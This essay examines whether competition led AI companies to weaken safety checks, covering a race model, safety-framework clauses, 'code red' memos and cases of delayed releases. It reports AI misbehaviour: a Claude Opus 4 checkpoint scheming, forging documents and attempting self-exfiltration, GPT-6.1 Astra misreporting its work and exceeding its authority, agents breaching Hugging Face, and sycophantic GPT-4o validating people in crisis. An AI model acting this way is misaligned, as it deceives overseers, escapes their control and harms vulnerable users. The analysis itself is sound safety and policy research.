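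Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, makes a narrower claim that does not depend on pressure from rivals. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In 2020 she had tested how the company's technology handled questions about suicide and eating disorders, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance.

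The claim that a company falls behind its rivals by waiting is the only part of the argument that involves competition. The other parts could be true of a company with no rivals, so evidence that OpenAI cared about growth is not by itself evidence that competition caused a release.

### Two companies and one safety check

An invented example shows how competition could have this effect. Companies A and B each have a new model and can either release it now or finish a safety check first. The market is worth 10. They split it equally if they release at the same time; otherwise the first to release gets 8 and the other gets 2. Releasing an unchecked model causes expected harm of 8, of which the company bears 2 through lawsuits, repairs and lost trust. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's.

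| | B checks first | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A checks first** | 5, 5 | 2, 6 |
| **A releases now** | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |

A and B each earn 1 more by releasing now, whatever the other does. Both therefore release and earn 3 each, although each would have earned 5 if both had checked. The table does not include the remaining 6 of harm from each release, which falls on other people.

The result depends on the numbers chosen. A company gains 3 by going first and loses 2. If it bore half the harm, it would lose 4 and would do better to check, regardless of what its rival did. Legal liability could have this effect, and so could a manager who correctly predicts how embarrassing a withdrawal would be.

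Repeated competition can also give companies a reason to check their models. Suppose that two companies play this game repeatedly, and each checks its models until the other releases one unchecked, after which neither ever checks again. The first company to skip its checks gains an extra 1 in that round but loses 2 in every later one. It ends up no better off, on average, if the chance of another round is always at least one in three. AI companies release models often enough to meet that condition easily. GPT-5.2, for example, came out less than a month after GPT-5.1. But each company has to be able to see whether the other did its checks, which is hard if the other publishes no system card. A missing system card can therefore weaken a rival's reason to be careful, as well as leave the public uninformed.

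A company may also release a faulty model when it has no rival. A monopolist in this example would earn 10 by checking and 8 by releasing now, so it would check. But the fault might be flattery, which the check would remove and which brings in an extra 3 because people use the product more. Releasing now would then earn 11, so the monopolist would skip the check. OpenAI's decision on HH looks more like this case, because users came back to HH more often and OpenAI had no known rival launch to match.

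### When does a race disappear?

In the two-company example, companies take risks because other people bear most of the harm. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a situation in which companies take risks even though a disaster would ruin them too.

In their model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. Success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as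 a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

*s* × *e* / μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

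If μ is at least *e* × *n*, every team takes full precautions. This happens when teams care little about who wins, when there are few teams, or when skill matters so much that cutting corners on safety gives little advantage.

It gets worse when teams know more. If each team knows its own capability, the weak ones cut corners to catch up. If all capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners whenever the runner-up is close. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these probabilities of disaster:

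| Situation | Capabilities unknown | Each team knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Same, with enmity halved | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Same as the first row, with μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, μ = 2, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The two right-hand columns are more relevant to 2025, because companies could compare their models on public leaderboards. In those columns, lower enmity and a larger role for skill reduce the danger but do not remove it.

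The model fits the releases of 2025 only loosely. It describes one race with one winner, whereas a chatbot company that launches second can launch again next month. It also assumes that cutting safety gives a company a meaningful lead. Checking HH for flattery might have taken an afternoon, or a few days with repairs, and would hardly have changed OpenAI's position. A race explains that decision poorly, but it better explains the shortened o3 tests, because ending a test early saves time, which matters in a race.

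### Safety rules that depend on rivals

The best evidence that companies expected competition to strain their safety rules is in the rules themselves. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system, provided, among other conditions, that it announces the change and stays more protective than the rival. OpenAI says it will stay more protective to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". The clause applies only if the rival's system has reached OpenAI's High or Critical level in one of the areas the framework tracks. OpenAI may then adjust only the safeguards for that area, so it could not have used the clause to excuse flattery in HH.

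OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI does not require this to be announced publicly. A rival's careless release could therefore make OpenAI's model seem to add less risk, without anyone formally lowering a requirement.

Anthropic had a similar clause and loosened it. According to Williams and Freund, its original policy of September 2023 allowed weaker restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed them if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

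These clauses show what the companies thought might happen, but not that a rival's launch weakened any particular check. That would be easy to establish in OpenAI's case, because the company has to announce any use of its clause.

### "Code Orange" and "code red"

Internal memos are more direct evidence of how decisions were made. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he described "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and said that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

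The safer version was GPT-5, which flattered people less than GPT-4o and pushed back more against delusions. Some users found it cold. In the memo, a senior manager treated this reaction to a safer model as a competitive problem, as one would expect from the argument from incentives. But the company could have pursued the 5% goal harmlessly, for instance with faster answers or better search. The memo shows that competition put pressure on the product team, but we would need to know what the team then changed to conclude that the pressure made ChatGPT less safe.

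On 1 December Sam Altman declared a "code red" after Google's Gemini 3 had topped industry leaderboards. Google had declared its own code red three years earlier in response to ChatGPT (Goldman, 2025, in Fortune). Altman delayed work on advertising and AI agents, and told staff to pause side projects such as the video generator Sora for eight weeks and improve ChatGPT.

In the memo, he also told them to improve it through "better use of user signals", according to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal report (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025). These signals include the one-click ratings that had helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic. The company's internal dashboards showed that relying on them had also significantly increased the number of daily users. Altman believed that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects and could now benefit from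 using them.

This is the strongest evidence in the memos because it connects a rival's success to a specific training choice that OpenAI knew was risky. But it does not show that the company repeated its mistake, because the risk depends on how much weight OpenAI gave the ratings and whether it tested the result for flattery.

The code red may also have brought forward the release of GPT-5.2. According to Sun (2025) on the news site TMTPost, The Verge reported on 5 December that OpenAI had moved the release from later that month to 9 December, citing people familiar with the company's plans. The model came out on 11 December. IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'* (2025) reports that some employees apparently wanted to postpone the release to develop the model further.

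OpenAI executives told reporters that it would be wrong to see GPT-5.2 as a response to Gemini 3 (Axios, *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble*, 2025). Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, said that the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". Executives also said that business customers had been trying the model for several weeks, so a version of it must have existed before the code red (Kahn, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, 2025).

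That is good evidence that OpenAI didn't build the model in a panic, but weak evidence about when it planned to release it. A company can finish a model in November, plan to release it in late December, and then decide to launch earlier. Before the launch, The Verge's sources gave a date that was off by only two days, which makes them fairly credible. Competition probably did lead OpenAI to release GPT-5.2 earlier than planned, by less than three weeks.

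GPT-5.2 shows that a rival can affect a release date, but it adds little evidence that competition weakens safety testing. An earlier launch can be harmless if the safety tests are already finished, and Kahn mentions no test that OpenAI shortened or dropped. Simo told reporters that the model had improved on almost every dimension of safety. Some staff reportedly wanted a delay to make the model better, which is not in itself a safety concern.

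The pressure was also smaller than it had seemed, because Gemini 3 affected ChatGPT less than Altman had feared, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* (2025). A company that overestimates its rivals will hurry just as much as one that judges them correctly, but the market has not forced it to, and better judgement by its managers would have helped.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

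Anthropic has blamed competition for a change in its safety rules more openly than any other company. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had included a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026.

The new policy argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", in a passage quoted by PC Gamer. The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons why the old policy no longer worked:

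- **Unclear test results.** Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But the tests do not show that the risk is high either, which makes it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act.
- **Politics.** Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and had come to favour competitiveness and growth.
- **Requirements that one company cannot meet alone.** The research organisation RAND has described a security standard against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

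Williams and Freund report another reason, which has more to do with internal incentives. Under the old policy, Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because a declaration would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It kept its existing safeguards and promised to try to match a competitor's if they are more effective and cost about the same. But it used to start with strict future requirements that it could lower if rivals did not follow, and it now starts with looser ones that it will tighten if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

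Anthropic's explanation is direct evidence of how its leaders saw their choices. The change also lost the company some people's trust, and its leaders would have had little reason to accept that if they had thought the pledge would never harm the company. But a company would say its rivals left it no choice whether or not it was true. Williams and Freund point out that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treated the change largely as a matter of trust and asked how far Anthropic had broken its promises.

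The change came after the releases of 2025 and concerned dangers from more capable models, so it cannot explain HH or Grok 4. Anthropic's own record also limits the argument from competition. In May 2025, facing the same competitors, it introduced stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons without waiting for anyone else, and it says it did so "at reasonable costs". A company can evidently take some precautions on its own. The argument is most convincing for safeguards that are very expensive or would stop a company from releasing models for months.

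### Different choices under similar pressure

Companies in the same market behaved differently, which suggests that competition left managers real choices and that some chose worse than others. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, while OpenAI still had none in its release process three years later. OpenAI published o3's system card on launch day, while Google and xAI took weeks to publish theirs. Some companies have also held back models while their rivals went ahead.

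The comparison is weaker than it looks because the companies faced somewhat different pressures. Anthropic's Claude was especially popular with businesses, Kahn notes, while ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of ordinary users who could leave at any moment. The race model also predicts that companies in different positions will behave differently. When there are two teams with full enmity and each knows only its own capability, a team with a capability of 1.5 chooses a safety level of 0.75, and one with a capability of 0.5 chooses 0.25. If a company that is behind takes more risks, the reason may be its position rather than its culture.

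Comparing two decisions by the same company avoids some of this difficulty. OpenAI began to roll out HH eight days after it had published o3's system card on time. It faced the same competitors both times, but it had promised to publish its severe-risk results and had no rule about testers' doubts. This favours the explanation that management was at fault, although it also fits the claim that pressure overrides checks that are not binding.

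A longer comparison, however, suggests that competition mattered. In 2020 OpenAI's staff disagreed over whether to let Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends, use the company's technology. Some thought it too risky, while others thought adults should be free to do as they liked. The two companies stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for "adult content". In October 2025, when it faced far more competition, OpenAI planned to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Competition may be part of the reason, but much else had changed. OpenAI now had a consumer product and planned to verify users' ages. It had also hired thousands of people, many of them from technology companies that Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe as aiming to keep users "glued to a screen". Those employees may have brought that aim with them regardless of competition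 from Google.

Competition is least convincing as an explanation for the missing reports. Once a company has run its safety tests, publishing the main results takes little time and need not delay the launch. A company might worry about bad publicity or telling rivals too much, but it could leave out the sensitive details, as the Seoul commitments allow. If xAI had results when it launched Grok 4, it could have published a short summary that day without falling behind OpenAI or Google.

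Competition remains a plausible cause of shortened tests, but nobody has properly measured its effect. Doing so would require a company's planned and actual testing times over a series of releases, and its rivals' launch dates. Competition would be the likely cause if the company shortened tests mainly when a rival had just launched or was about to, while an internal cause would be more likely if it shortened them just as often at other times.

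## When have safety findings delayed or stopped a release?

Companies have held models back over safety even when rivals were going ahead. Several costly delays would be evidence against the argument that launch incentives override safety checks too often, especially if the companies had no outside reason to be careful. A single delay does not refute that argument, because checks could still be overridden too often in other launches.

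Six cases are public enough to compare, though most of what outsiders know about them comes from the companies.

| Model | Concern, and who raised it | What the company held back | For how long | Commercial cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Frequent scheming in an early checkpoint (Apollo Research) | That checkpoint, which Anthropic trained further | No known delay | Unknown |
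| gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | No published finding; OpenAI wanted more tests | The whole release | About three weeks | Probably small, since OpenAI gives the model away |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Hacking ability (Anthropic) | General access | About two months | Unknown; selected partners could still buy access |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Hacking ability (OpenAI's tests and experts) | Parts of training and release, then the most advanced hacking features | "Several weeks"; the features stayed limited at launch | "Great cost and delays" to research, without a figure |
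| Muse, Meta's AI agent, 2026 | No published finding | The whole release | "Several months" | Unknown |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Misreporting its work and exceeding its authority (OpenAI researchers) | This version, permanently | 50 days from cancellation to a successor | Unknown; OpenAI had other models to sell |

### Did Anthropic follow Apollo's advice?

Anthropic hired Apollo Research to look for sabotage in an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports that Apollo advised against deploying this checkpoint "either internally or externally" because it schemed so often when deception was useful. The checkpoint had tried to write self-spreading programs, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for later versions of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice and did not consider the checkpoint capable of causing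 a catastrophe.

Anthropic had noticed similar behaviour and attributed most of it to the checkpoint's tendency to obey harmful system prompts. It then discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning data that contained such prompts. It restored the data and changed other parts of the training.

Anthropic released Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 without results from Apollo's tests on the final version. Based on its own tests of similar scenarios, Anthropic believed that the model now behaved roughly like others already in use. Anthropic later allowed Apollo to compare the released version with the checkpoint, and Apollo published the results in *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025). When Apollo gave the model no goal, or gave it one without urging the model to pursue it, the released version schemed about half as often as the checkpoint, though still more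 than any of Anthropic's Sonnet models. When Apollo told the model that nothing except its goal mattered, the two versions' scheming rates did not differ significantly.

It is unclear whether Apollo's advice affected the launch. Apollo has since called it a "soft recommendation" to investigate and do more safety training before release, and is unsure whether it was too cautious. When it gave the advice, Apollo did not know how Anthropic had trained the checkpoint or which safeguards would surround it. Anthropic would probably have trained an early checkpoint further anyway. The warning may have helped the company repair the model, but nobody has reported that it moved the launch date.

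Anthropic also released Opus 4 with a related fault that the company itself had found. Once the model believed that it had begun copying itself out of Anthropic's servers, it generally continued. Anthropic added targeted training against this so late that the behaviour was "still largely present" in the final version. The company relied on its security to stop a real attempt.

Separately, Anthropic launched Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections against misuse and theft, because it could not rule out that the model would help people develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, though it had not established that the model had crossed the danger threshold. This is better evidence of restraint than the response to Apollo, since Anthropic made what it called "significant investments" to guard against a risk it had not confirmed. A month earlier, OpenAI had released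 HH despite its testers' doubts.

### Delays without a published finding

OpenAI twice postponed gpt-oss, an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and retrain. In June 2025, Sam Altman put off the release because of "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’*. In July, the week before the planned launch, he postponed it again for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). OpenAI released the model on 5 August, according to Goldman's *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (2025).

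Aidan Clark, who leads research at OpenAI, explained the caution over its open-weight model by saying that "this one can't be deprecated". OpenAI had defended quick releases partly by arguing that it could also withdraw a model quickly. That defence does not apply to an open-weight model, because OpenAI cannot recall the copies or stop people from training the safeguards away.

OpenAI tested how dangerous gpt-oss could become if someone fine-tuned it to cause harm. Critics of o3 had complained that the company no longer ran such tests on its newest models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes training one version of gpt-oss on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to the web, and another on hacking challenges. Both versions were less capable than o3, though in biology gpt-oss might add slightly to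 what existing open-weight models could do. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached the High risk level in either area, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

OpenAI has not said which of these tests it ran in the extra three weeks, and Altman did not mention any result that worried him. The delay is therefore evidence that OpenAI would sometimes rather miss a launch date than cut a test short, but it is not a known case of a bad finding stopping a launch.

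Meta has disclosed even less about Muse. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg wrote in September 2026 that the company had delayed it by several months to work on safety and security. Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo necesario"* (2026) identifies Muse as Meta's personal AI agent. Zuckerberg did not describe a finding or give the original launch date. He also had a reason to mention the delay, since it supported his argument that each company could set a safe pace by itself. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had just called for slower AI development.

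His wider argument contradicts the argument from incentives. He thinks the market and the law both reward safety, because people will reject agents that do not do what they ask and companies face serious liability when their models cause harm. This is plausible for an agent that deletes the wrong files, but not for HH, whose flattery made people come back more often.

### Holding back the most dangerous skills

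Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in critical infrastructure. The company offered it only to selected partners, including members of Project Glasswing, a consortium set up to repair such flaws before attackers could use them. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic also published a 244-page system card, its first for a model without a commercial release. By contrast, xAI had sold Grok 4 without a system card.

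On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class. It automatically passes certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic accepted that this would also divert some legitimate work. A small group of defenders and infrastructure providers received Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic had said in April that wider access would depend on whether it could build good enough safeguards, and Anthropic itself judged when they were good enough.

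OpenAI reached a similar finding about GPT-6 Astra. It announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

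On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and said that the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release "over the past several weeks". OpenAI had not published a launch date, so outsiders cannot tell how late the model was. OpenAI used some of the time to train Astra to refuse harmful requests. In the company's tests of attempts to bypass the safeguards against hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At launch, OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers, as it had told Axios it would in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

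OpenAI had another reason to slow down. During a hacking test that summer, its agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI did not find out until a week later, according to Fortune (2026). Astra was not involved in the break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the break-in and Astra's abilities. The company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks because of the break-in, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. The limits on Astra's hacking features are better evidence than these pauses that a finding about the model itself affected its release.

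The staff who tested Astra also had more formal support than the people who tried HH. OpenAI's framework already included hacking as a risk and required stronger safeguards for a model at the Critical level. The testers had to show that Astra might have reached that level, but they didn't have to persuade anyone that reaching it mattered.

### The model that OpenAI cancelled

GPT-6.1 Astra resembles HH most closely because the problem was its behaviour. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking. *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*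 (NDTV Profit) reports that researchers had flagged the behaviour during internal testing.

The model had also improved and was less likely to give up when a task became hard, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it still "didn't quite meet the bar". The company kept its 2025 promise to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, at least in this case.

This is strong evidence that a finding about behaviour can outweigh a product improvement. But unlike HH's testers, the researchers had test results that compared the model with its predecessor, and they had found a fault that customers would dislike. A business that lets an agent work unsupervised needs an honest account of what the agent did, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to act on the finding. It lacked that reason with HH, the faulty model that users preferred.

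The circumstances also made a release riskier for OpenAI. Florida's attorney general had sued the company in June and was asking a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after an agent got around its internet restrictions, and the pause may have left no time to repair GPT-6.1 Astra by October. The argument from incentives predicts restraint in such conditions, because a lawsuit or a public break-in makes a company expect to bear a larger share of the harm.

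Other pressures favoured a launch. Anthropic released its Sonnet 5.5 model on the day of the cancellation, and OpenAI's annual developer conference was about to begin. OpenAI was willing to start the conference without its new model.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, days before Anthropic's stock market debut, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers got an upgrade 17 to 47 days later than planned, depending on the intended day in October.

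Jain had objected to GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how it reported its work, and the GPT-6.2 models had a similar weakness. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), citing OpenAI's system card, reports that they more often left out obstacles they had met when describing their work. In early tests they were also worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting attempts to get round their rules. OpenAI adjusted the limits on what the models refuse and said it was investigating the omissions. The omissions may have been much less serious than GPT-6.1 Astra's deception, but without comparable rates for both models, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI had largely fixed the problem or accepted more of it.

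### How much did the companies give up?

None of the companies has published the cost of delaying a release. It is roughly the extra profit per week from the new model multiplied by the number of weeks of delay, plus the value of any customers who leave for good. This is usually much less than the new model's expected revenue, because customers can keep using the older models.

Suppose a company earns 100 a week from its existing models and would earn 105 with a new one. A seven-week delay would cost it 35. If the company had nothing else to sell, the same delay would cost it 735.

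OpenAI had relatively little business to lose when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month, and customers who wanted something newer could stay with OpenAI and use GPT-6.1 Sol. Sol was a lighter model for everyday work that cost developers a fifth as much as GPT-6 Astra, according to prices reported by Infobae.

Anthropic did not put Mythos Preview on general sale, but it charged partners $25 per million input tokens (units of text) and $125 per million output tokens. The restriction may even have helped sell Fable 5 by convincing businesses of its power. Anthropic launched Fable 5 at twice the price of its Opus models.

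OpenAI made the best-documented sacrifice in its work on Astra. It wrote that securing its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone increased the computing power needed to run the monitored models by about 20%. Meta may have lost more by delaying Muse for months, but it has given outsiders no way to check.

Restraint can prevent harm even when a company gives up little by it. But these cases provide little evidence of whether a company would hold back its only competitive model for half a year, or remove a fault that its customers enjoyed.

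### Why nobody can count the warnings

Six cases of restraint and one well-documented override, HH, may not mean that companies usually heed warnings, because the two kinds of decision become public in different ways. Outsiders mostly learn of an overridden warning when an employee leaks it or the model fails conspicuously. They learn of a heeded warning when the company announces it, which is more likely if customers were already expecting the model or if the decision makes the company look responsible. A company that repairs a model before announcing a launch date has no delay to explain, so the warning may stay private.

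An invented calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that Mythos Preview and the two Astra models are the only known cases in which a warning changed a release, and HH is the only known override. The true share of overridden warnings then depends on how many of each kind stay hidden:

| Heeded warnings that become public | Overridden warnings that become public | Implied number heeded | Implied number overridden | Share overridden |
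|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 6 | 2 | 25% |
| 50% | 5% | 6 | 20 | 77% |
| 5% | 50% | 60 | 2 | 3% |

The same four public cases fit an industry that ignores most warnings and one that ignores almost none.

Publicity also makes testers look more accurate than they are. If a company overrides a mistaken tester, the model works normally and nobody writes about it, so the known overrides are mostly cases in which the tester was right. If a company heeds a mistaken warning, the public never sees how the unaltered model would have behaved, so the warning may seem correct.

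An outside evaluator's records are less skewed toward scandals because they include models that caused none. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists 16 assessments for company system cards between August 2024 and July 2026. Apollo is known to have advised against deployment in only one of them (about 6%), the assessment of Opus 4. That figure covers one evaluator, one type of risk, and only companies that chose to invite Apollo.

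Even this count may be too low. Apollo's summary of its Opus 4 assessment mentions the deception but not the advice, so Apollo may have omitted advice about other models too. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Apollo wrote only that it had "declined to provide any formal assessment". It gave no reason there, so it is unclear whether to count that model.

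## What was changed afterwards, and have the changes held?

OpenAI's mistake with HH looks correctable. The company noticed the fault within about three days, withdrew the model and publicly explained what had gone wrong. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams reviewed HH's training and found that they had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. The release process had no sycophancy test, but staff were already working on one, so the company could finish it sooner and run it before every launch. None of this required OpenAI to stop pursuing growth or wait for its rivals. On this view, HH is no better evidence of commercial pressure than an ordinary software bug.

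If commercial pressure did cause the mistake, the fixes should weaken once they become expensive, or a similar fault should appear somewhere that nobody has fixed. A period without faults after the reforms would not show whether they had worked, because most updates go well anyway. Suppose that one update in five would go wrong without any reform. There would still be a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance that the next five updates, roughly a year's worth for GPT-4o, would all go well. It would take 14 good updates in a row to bring that chance below 5%. A quicker test is to look at what the companies did when one of their new rules became inconvenient.

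### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI ended its post-mortem with a list of improvements, some much firmer than others.

| Promise | How firmly OpenAI worded it | What would show that OpenAI kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Block launches over personality, deception, reliability or hallucination | "We commit", even if A/B results look good | A launch stopped for such a reason |
| Add sycophancy tests to the release process | Already under way | Test results for each update |
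| Let volunteers try models before launch | "In some cases" | At least one such trial |
| Give hands-on testing more weight | A lesson to "take to heart" | A launch stopped because testers objected |
| Announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations | A plain promise | Release notes that name faults |

The most important promise was to block launches, and OpenAI acted on it when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results. OpenAI also promised to stop a launch on "qualitative signals" alone, which were the only evidence it had against HH. The cancellation doesn't show whether it would do so.

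Outsiders will find it hardest to check whether expert testers now have more influence. A company that takes its testers' objections more seriously but still launches over them would look the same from outside as one that ignores them.

The trial with volunteers could be more useful than it sounds, because vocal users are probably more likely to volunteer, and HH annoyed OpenAI's most vocal users even though it pleased the average participant in the A/B test. Volunteers asked for comments could also explain their complaints, which they can't do with a thumbs-up button. However, they may be unusually fond of the product. The promise also does little to bind OpenAI, which could keep it by running a single trial.

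In its first explanation, a few days before the post-mortem, OpenAI had also promised to change how it used feedback so that long-term satisfaction counted heavily, which addressed the cause more directly. A thumbs-up records how someone feels about one answer, and people may later regret advice they liked when they read it. But the company still has to choose a measure of long-term satisfaction. If it uses return rates, flattery will continue to score well. Even a survey after several weeks could miss the problem if it asked only about the chatbot, as the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests.

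### The version that OpenAI restored

OpenAI told users that it had returned them to a version of GPT-4o with "more balanced" behaviour. That version, which staff called GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Altman admitted that recent updates, including GG, had left ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

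This was a sensible emergency measure. GG had been running for about a month, OpenAI could restore it within a day, and its flattery was milder than HH's. Restoring an older version would have made the chatbot worse at useful work for hundreds of millions of people. "More balanced" was accurate as a comparison with HH, but users who read only OpenAI's announcement would probably have thought the flattery was gone.

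Keeping GG, a sycophantic version, as the default is harder to defend as a longer-term decision. OpenAI again chose measurable gains despite a fault in the model's manner. In April it could say that it had no test for the fault, but by May it knew about the fault and its chief executive had described it in public. OpenAI said that it was testing further fixes, but GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model until August. Because a missing test cannot explain this second choice, GG is better evidence than HH that OpenAI would accept some flattery in exchange for performance.

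### Who was harmed, and when?

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH, the most notorious version, probably caused few of these crises, because OpenAI withdrew it within a week. If the cases had been spread evenly over the six months from March to August, only one or two would have fallen in that time. Many of the reported crises also developed over weeks or months.

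The best-known case began before the update. In March, Adam Raine, a teenager in California, started talking to ChatGPT about suicide. He died in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family what he intended. His parents sued OpenAI in August, and the company then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

The count of 50 is a minimum because it includes only the cases reporters found. It doesn't measure how often ChatGPT made someone's condition worse, since some of these people might have had a crisis without it. Even so, the cases undermine the claim that OpenAI corrected the problem within days. OpenAI removed HH quickly, but ChatGPT had tended to validate whatever a user believed before HH, and it continued to do so afterwards.

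OpenAI was also poorly placed to notice, because its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. The company had argued that real-world use helps it find subtle faults. That worked for HH because users posted their funniest examples. People in a crisis mostly talked to the chatbot in private, so OpenAI had to look for them to learn from their use.

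After the release of GPT-5 in August, Johannes Heidecke's safety team at OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations. It estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and that 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, these shares correspond to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

The figures do not measure the damage done by HH or GG, because OpenAI took the sample after it had introduced a safer model. They also do not show that ChatGPT caused the symptoms, since any group of 800 million people includes many with psychosis or mania. The useful comparison would be with a similar sample from the spring. Some mental health professionals thought OpenAI was understating the danger. They told the reporters that people prone to delusional thinking, who could be 5% to 15% of the population, were among the most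 vulnerable to constant validation.

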